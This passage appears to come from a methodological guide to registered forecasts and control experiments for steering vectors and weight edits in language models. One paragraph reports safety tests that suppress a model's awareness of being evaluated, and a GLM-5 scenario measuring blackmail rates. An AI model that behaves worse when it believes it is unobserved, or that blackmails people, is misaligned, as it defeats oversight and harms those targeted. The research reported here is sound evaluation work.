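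(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

A lower score is better, and forecasting 50% for every vector would also have scored 0.25. Forecasting 70% for every vector would have scored 0.21 and been perfectly calibrated on these ten, but it wouldn't have shown which three would fail. Calibrated forecasts are therefore of little use unless they also differ between cases.

### Registering a forecast

In a retrospective test, the researcher can see the outcomes while choosing the predictor, the split and the score. A prospective test removes that opportunity:

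1. Publish the forecasts with a timestamp. Specify the vector or edit, layer, strengths, prompts and measured behaviours.
2. Specify the score, the baselines, the grounds for excluding a case and the result that would count as failure.
3. Run the interventions, and have someone who doesn't know the forecasts score the outputs.
4. Report every forecast, including the ones that failed or that nobody could score.

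*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the main argument for numerical pass marks. An author who sets a mark beforehand can't quietly substitute a weaker claim if the original claim misses it.

In Pinto's study, a feature of the unsteered models ranked the shifts between chat and agent use perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on four models and again on five, but it failed to predict the shift in a sixth. Before testing that model, Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the forecast that its shift would be positive and, after adjusting for scale, the largest of the six. The shift was negative, and the model reached half of the full effect in the agent setting at 62% of the strength it needed in chat.

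A perfect ranking of four models is weak evidence, because a useless feature will produce one by chance one time in 24. Someone who tries 20 unrelated useless features has a 57% chance that at least one will rank the models perfectly. With five models, the chance for a single feature drops to one in 120, but the same few models then have to be used both to find the pattern and to check it.

Registering a decision rule doesn't guarantee that the test could have failed. Pinto checked 299 registered decision rules against the analysis code and found two, both from a completed study, whose possible verdicts the code could not report. Running the analysis on invented data that contradict the forecast is a simple way to check that it can report a failure.

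### Registered forecasts in interpretability

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) report a fairly large registered test of steering. They studied cases where a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They used a first batch of 1,000 solutions from five models to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass marks. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 2,253 more solutions. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 held.

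One of the correct predictions was that steering would fail in Phi-4. It flipped only about 4% of the wrong minus signs there, compared with up to 93% in other models. A method that always predicts success would have missed this. But the second batch contained new problems for the same five models, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted Phi-4's resistance without data from Phi-4. The 93% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 14 cases in Llama-3.3-70B, of which 13 flipped (95% confidence interval from about 66% to almost 100%).

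Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers that always push toward minus should be easy to steer, while layers that strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen should be hard to steer. Researchers could register this explanation as a prediction for new models in a later test. The paper's own results count against it, because Llama's layers are of the kind that should be hard to steer.

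Other studies keep records that make their failures easy to find. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging the weights of several models, lists 14 predictions and the confidence placed in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. The study recorded every change of plan in a new dated version and kept the verdict reached under the old rules. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as registered, exploratory or a pilot, with a separate label for those whose interpretation rule was set after the data were available but before the result was known. It reports one registered gain of 6.4 percentage points as "unclear" because the gain missed its pass mark of 8.25.

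Forecasts can be useful without formal registration. A team led by Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) studied a neural network trained to find cheese in a maze. Each member recorded predictions as the work went on, to guard against hindsight bias, and the team invited readers to write down their own before seeing the results.

### Comparing decisions

These tests measure how accurate forecasts are, but a forecast's usefulness depends on what a developer would have done without it. Suppose 20 of 200 candidate vectors seriously weaken refusals, and the developer can test only 40. Picking 40 at random would find four of the 20 on average. If the developer would find six by choosing vectors with their usual check and ten by choosing them with the forecast, the forecast has added four. A developer who can test all 200 would gain nothing from the forecast.

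For this comparison, the researcher must run all 200 vectors once to also learn what each method missed. If both methods follow fixed rules, the researcher can then apply them to the same candidates. If developers make the final choice, only a random subset of them should receive the forecast, because developers may ignore an accurate forecast or trust a poor one.

Duan's comparison of SAE features comes close to this design, since Duan steers with both recommended features from the forecast and features picked at random. Duan also defined the verdicts in advance. A result counted as strong only if the recommended features did better than the worst-ranked ones, rather than the random ones, on both stability and side effects. Such a comparison should measure an outcome the developer cares about, such as the number of harmful answers after deployment, because that number can stay the same even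 when the recommended features are more stable.

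## Controls for steering and editing experiments

A forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Suppose someone predicts that a vector built for candour will make a model admit more mistakes, and it does. The vector may have worked as intended, but a random vector might have done the same, or the judge might simply prefer the longer answers that steering produced. The reason matters for the next forecast, because an effect of general disturbance is no evidence that the vector will make the model candid elsewhere. Different explanations need different controls:

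| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of that size would do it | Random vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts, matched in size; null edits |
| The text got worse | Tests of coherence and ability; comparison at equal intended effect |
| The prompts already elicited the behaviour | The unsteered model on the same prompts |
| A different behaviour raised the score | Mirrored prompts, reversed answer options |
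| The judge responds to length or style | A second judge, human ratings |
| One of many effects passed by luck | Correction for multiple comparisons |

### Random vectors of the same length

Suppose a vector raises a behaviour from 10% to 40% of answers, and twenty random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens, raise it to 30% on average. Then 20 points of the 30-point rise come from disturbing the activation at all, and only 10 are specific to the vector's direction.

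The average doesn't show how unusual the vector is among random ones. A permutation p-value does:

p = (1 + number of random vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random vectors)

If none of the 20 random vectors reaches 40%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest value 20 draws can give. If three reach it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19. Neither p-value accounts for sampling error in the 40% itself. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error on that 40% is about 10 points, as large as the specific effect.

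Studies differ on how much random vectors affect a model's behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested 109 steering settings for seven behaviours in four models. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. Raj treats the comparisons for individual settings as descriptive, because each used only 20 random vectors. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and found that random directions had 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found little or no effect from random planes in five of six models. Experimenters therefore have to measure the effect of random directions for each model and behaviour.

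### Equal length does not mean equal disturbance

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model's output by different amounts, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. A comparison at equal length can therefore make a steering vector look more specific than it is. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured the disturbance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and unsteered output. At a strength of 20, the divergence was 0.076 for the steering vector and 0.041 for random vectors of equal length. Results at other strengths suggest that the random vectors would have needed a strength of about 27 to reach 0.076.

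Luo and colleagues instead give every vector the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv)

where v has length 1, c is the strength and F is a matrix (the Fisher information) that records how strongly each direction affects the output probabilities. If vᵀFv is 0.08 for the steering vector and 0.02 for a random one, the random vector needs twice the strength. The researchers set these strengths without looking at scores for the target behaviour, so they could not tune the comparison to get a particular result. Raj also matched random vectors by KL divergence, using prompts from the other six behaviours, and they still had almost no effect.

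### Controls that resemble the steering vector

In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the steering vector and to most directions that the model uses, so a steering vector can easily have a larger effect than a random one. Shih and colleagues also compared their vectors with non-random ones of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector only 0.18, so a random control alone would have made the target vector look specific to its task. However, three non-random comparison vectors had larger effects than the target vector, from 0.61 to 0.67.

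Another control rebuilds the vector from the same texts after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs. These shuffled vectors can be too similar to the original. For example, three pairs with the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0) have the average (3, 0). Swapping the labels of the third pair gives the average (1, 0), which becomes the original vector when rescaled to the original length. Swapping either of the other pairs gives a vector with a cosine of 0.83 with the original. Swapping two or three pairs gives the same directions reversed, so no shuffle of these pairs produces an unrelated vector.

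Luo and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3-14B, where a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Failing to beat controls this similar to the original is weak evidence against specificity, and the researchers recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result. The average effect of shuffled vectors can also be near zero, as in Raj's study, even if individual vectors have an effect, because aligned and reversed vectors cancel out.

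If a steering vector outperforms random directions, its direction matters, but other vectors may also work. In data from Luo and colleagues, vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original still had 73% of its effect.

Developers have begun to use these controls in safety tests. *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing. Anthropic suppressed representations related to evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) and measured the effect on its alignment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that misaligned behaviour rose under one vector, while other vectors and random controls had "substantially smaller effects".

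The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to a second-hand summary by gentic.news, vectors for unrelated concepts, such as where things go on a shelf, changed the blackmail rate as much as the evaluation vectors did. If that is right, more blackmail under steering wouldn't show that GLM-5 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

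### Null edits

The equivalent control for a weight edit is a null edit, which runs the same procedure with a target answer the model already gives, such as "Seattle" for the location of the Space Needle. Any damage it causes comes from the procedure, not from a new fact.

Without rescaling, a null edit is usually too small to be a fair control. If the model already answers "Seattle", ROME's new value v* can stay close to the old value Wk*, so the difference r between them is small. The experimenter can scale r up to the length it has in the real edit, which scales the whole update by the same factor.

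Another control is to keep the key and replace r with a random vector of the same length. The random edit leaks into every other fact as much as the real one does, because the leakage fraction doesn't depend on r. Suppose accuracy on related facts falls by 6 points after the real edit and by 4 after random ones. Only 2 points of the drop then depend on the content of the edit, so a forecast based on the new fact's meaning can be credited with at most those 2.

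### When the text gets worse

Steering that damages a model's text can look successful. For example, if a judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, it will count gibberish as compliance. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring their perplexity on high-quality text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises when the model predicts the text less well.

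An experimenter should compare the side effects of two vectors at strengths where both have the same intended effect. Suppose one vector raises politeness by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 4, while another raises politeness by 10 and lowers accuracy by 3. The second seems less harmful to accuracy only because it raises politeness less.

Raj instead sets a maximum loss on three benchmarks and looks for the strongest steering within that limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings kept their gain and stayed within the limit on new data, although strict confidence bounds may explain some of the failures. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. On average, the settings chosen under the 3-point limit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% and lowered accuracy on maths word problems by 10 points. Only 14 of the 56 drops in maths accuracy were statistically clear, but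 the average shows that a model can stay within the limit on three benchmarks and still get worse at something else.

Leaving out broken answers can also bias a result. For each prompt, Raj compared an unsteered answer with answers steered in both directions, and dropped all three if any never ended. This removed 12 of 288 sets, but 7 of those were among the 24 sets for steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal. The remaining scores cover only the prompts on which steering didn't break the text, so to interpret them, readers need to know how many sets were dropped.

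### The unsteered model

In 2024, Pres and colleagues argued that evaluations of steering relied mainly on subjective demonstrations. They called for evaluations that use realistic open-ended contexts, consider the model's probabilities as well as its text, give scores that are comparable across behaviours, and include an informative baseline.

The baseline matters because a model may already do what the vector is supposed to make it do. In one experiment, the unsteered model already preferred most truthful continuations to false ones, so high truthfulness after steering would have been weak evidence that the vector worked. The evaluation therefore focused on the continuations where the unsteered preference was weakest, such as the bottom quarter, and scored wanted and unwanted continuations separately. A vector for short-sighted choices made the unwanted continuations less likely, as intended,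 but it also made the wanted ones less likely, which scoring only the unwanted ones would have missed.

Token probabilities can also show an effect that a single sampled answer doesn't. When the model was steered with the same vector and asked about waiting for a better car, it chose "latter", the patient option. But "immediate" was just as likely, at 0.39, and without steering it wasn't among the ten most likely tokens.

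### Other changes that raise the same score

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy might just make the model contradict people. Luo and colleagues tested for this with 64 facts, each presented in one prompt where the user is wrong and another where the user is right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector raised scores on the prompts where the user was wrong in all four combinations, but in three of them it also lowered scores on the prompts where the user was right. This pattern looks more like general opposition to the user than factual correction.

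Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because a vector can push the model toward an answer's label instead of its content. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answers and about zero with reversed ones. A vector that affected only the model's preference for an answer's content should have worked equally well with both. Random controls used only with the original answers would not have revealed the difference.

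Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, define intervention fidelity as how closely an intervention's effect on a model matches the intended effect. When they steered models to reduce social bias, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

An overall score can hide this. Suppose a model gives 40% stereotyped, 40% unstereotyped and 20% unrelated answers:

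| | Stereotyped | Unstereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Vector A | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Vector B | 40% | 55% | 5% |

Both vectors raise the share of unstereotyped answers by 15 points, but only A reduces stereotyping. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates the variation in activations in fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. Their comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned models covers only social bias.

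*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) similarly separates efficacy (whether the target property changes) from specificity (whether only that property changes). It points out that existing evaluations of steering to reduce excessive refusal focus on efficacy.

### Checking the judge

Raj hid from the judge model which answers were steered. This prevents the judge from favouring the expected result, but it can still favour long or confident answers. A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's biases. In Ong and colleagues' study, the two judges' scores agreed closely with each other, but for most behaviours the main judge's scores agreed much less closely with a human rater's.

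Luo and colleagues had three people rate free-text answers, and the raters agreed almost perfectly. Their automatic judge had a macro-F1 of 0.56 against the human ratings, below the 0.80 they had required in advance, so they treated its results as descriptive. By the human ratings, steering raised the share of correct facts given to mistaken users by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by less than 2 in Qwen3-14B. In the mirrored test, which was scored without a judge, steering had succeeded only in Qwen, so the two measurements led to opposite conclusions about which model the vector worked in.

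An experimenter can check for a length bias by lengthening some unsteered answers without changing the behaviour and seeing whether their scores rise. Reversing the vector is another check. In Raj's study, steering toward hallucination raised the judge's score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering away from it raised the score by the same amount. A simple push toward or away from hallucination would not raise the score in both directions, so the cause may be general disturbance or a quirk of the judge. Nobody compared these scores with human ratings.

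### Many comparisons

If a vector changes nothing and an experimenter tests 67 behaviours at the 5% level, three or four will appear to change by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 97%.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01 and accepts only the first effect.
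- Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It accepts two effects.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/5 and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. It accepts three.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of any false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted effects (the false discovery rate). This suits a search for side effects that someone will examine further. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls this rate when it compares models before and after an intervention.

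A permutation test also needs more random vectors when its p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. Luo and colleagues began with 100 vectors for each of three kinds of control. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have met their 1% standard. They then used 320 of each kind. Testing 67 behaviours at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 1,339 random vectors, so no effect could pass with only 20.

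### The subspace-patching illusion

A forecast about a mechanism can be right about the output and wrong about how the network produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can give the predicted answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then calculates

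output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h3. The activation h1 varies with the input but can't affect the output, while h2 could affect the output but is always zero. Here are the results of patching from the input 5 into the input 1:

| Patch | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
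| Only the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch adds (2, 2, 0). The difference in h1 between the two inputs determines its size, and the patch activates h2. Replacing both h1 and h2 in full doesn't change the output, even though the patch makes it look as if they carry x together. Removing the direction doesn't expose this mistake, because it gives the activations (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, just as if the direction did carry x.

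The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model names the recipient in a sentence about giving. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP activations that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 47%. The reduction was only 14% after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Patching all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the lead. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones.

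Similarly, a weight edit can succeed by creating a new pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that many ROME edits are roughly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. Without the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, those interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001. These pathways may explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where edits work.

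In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about the network's distributed representations, and that the check can also reject a good direction. In the small network, removing the part of h3 that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

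This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the output 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction. Neither version of the check distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps their roles.

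The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. But the patch halved the original answer's lead over the alternative, which Makelov and colleagues consider a large effect for one component, since three such components could change the answer. In the factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that fitting to one pair may produce a direction that only returns the other fact's answer.

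If a forecast concerns only the output of that exact patch, it is correct regardless of the route. The route matters when someone uses the result to predict another intervention. If h1 and h2 carried x, replacing both would change the output, but it doesn't. A good test therefore adds a different intervention, such as patching the whole component, and uses examples that were not used to find the direction. It should also report the change in logits and the share of answers that change. Repeating the search in a network with random weights shows how readily the method finds a direction when there is nothing to find. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where most steering happens, less prone to the illusion because no earlier component can bypass it at that token position.
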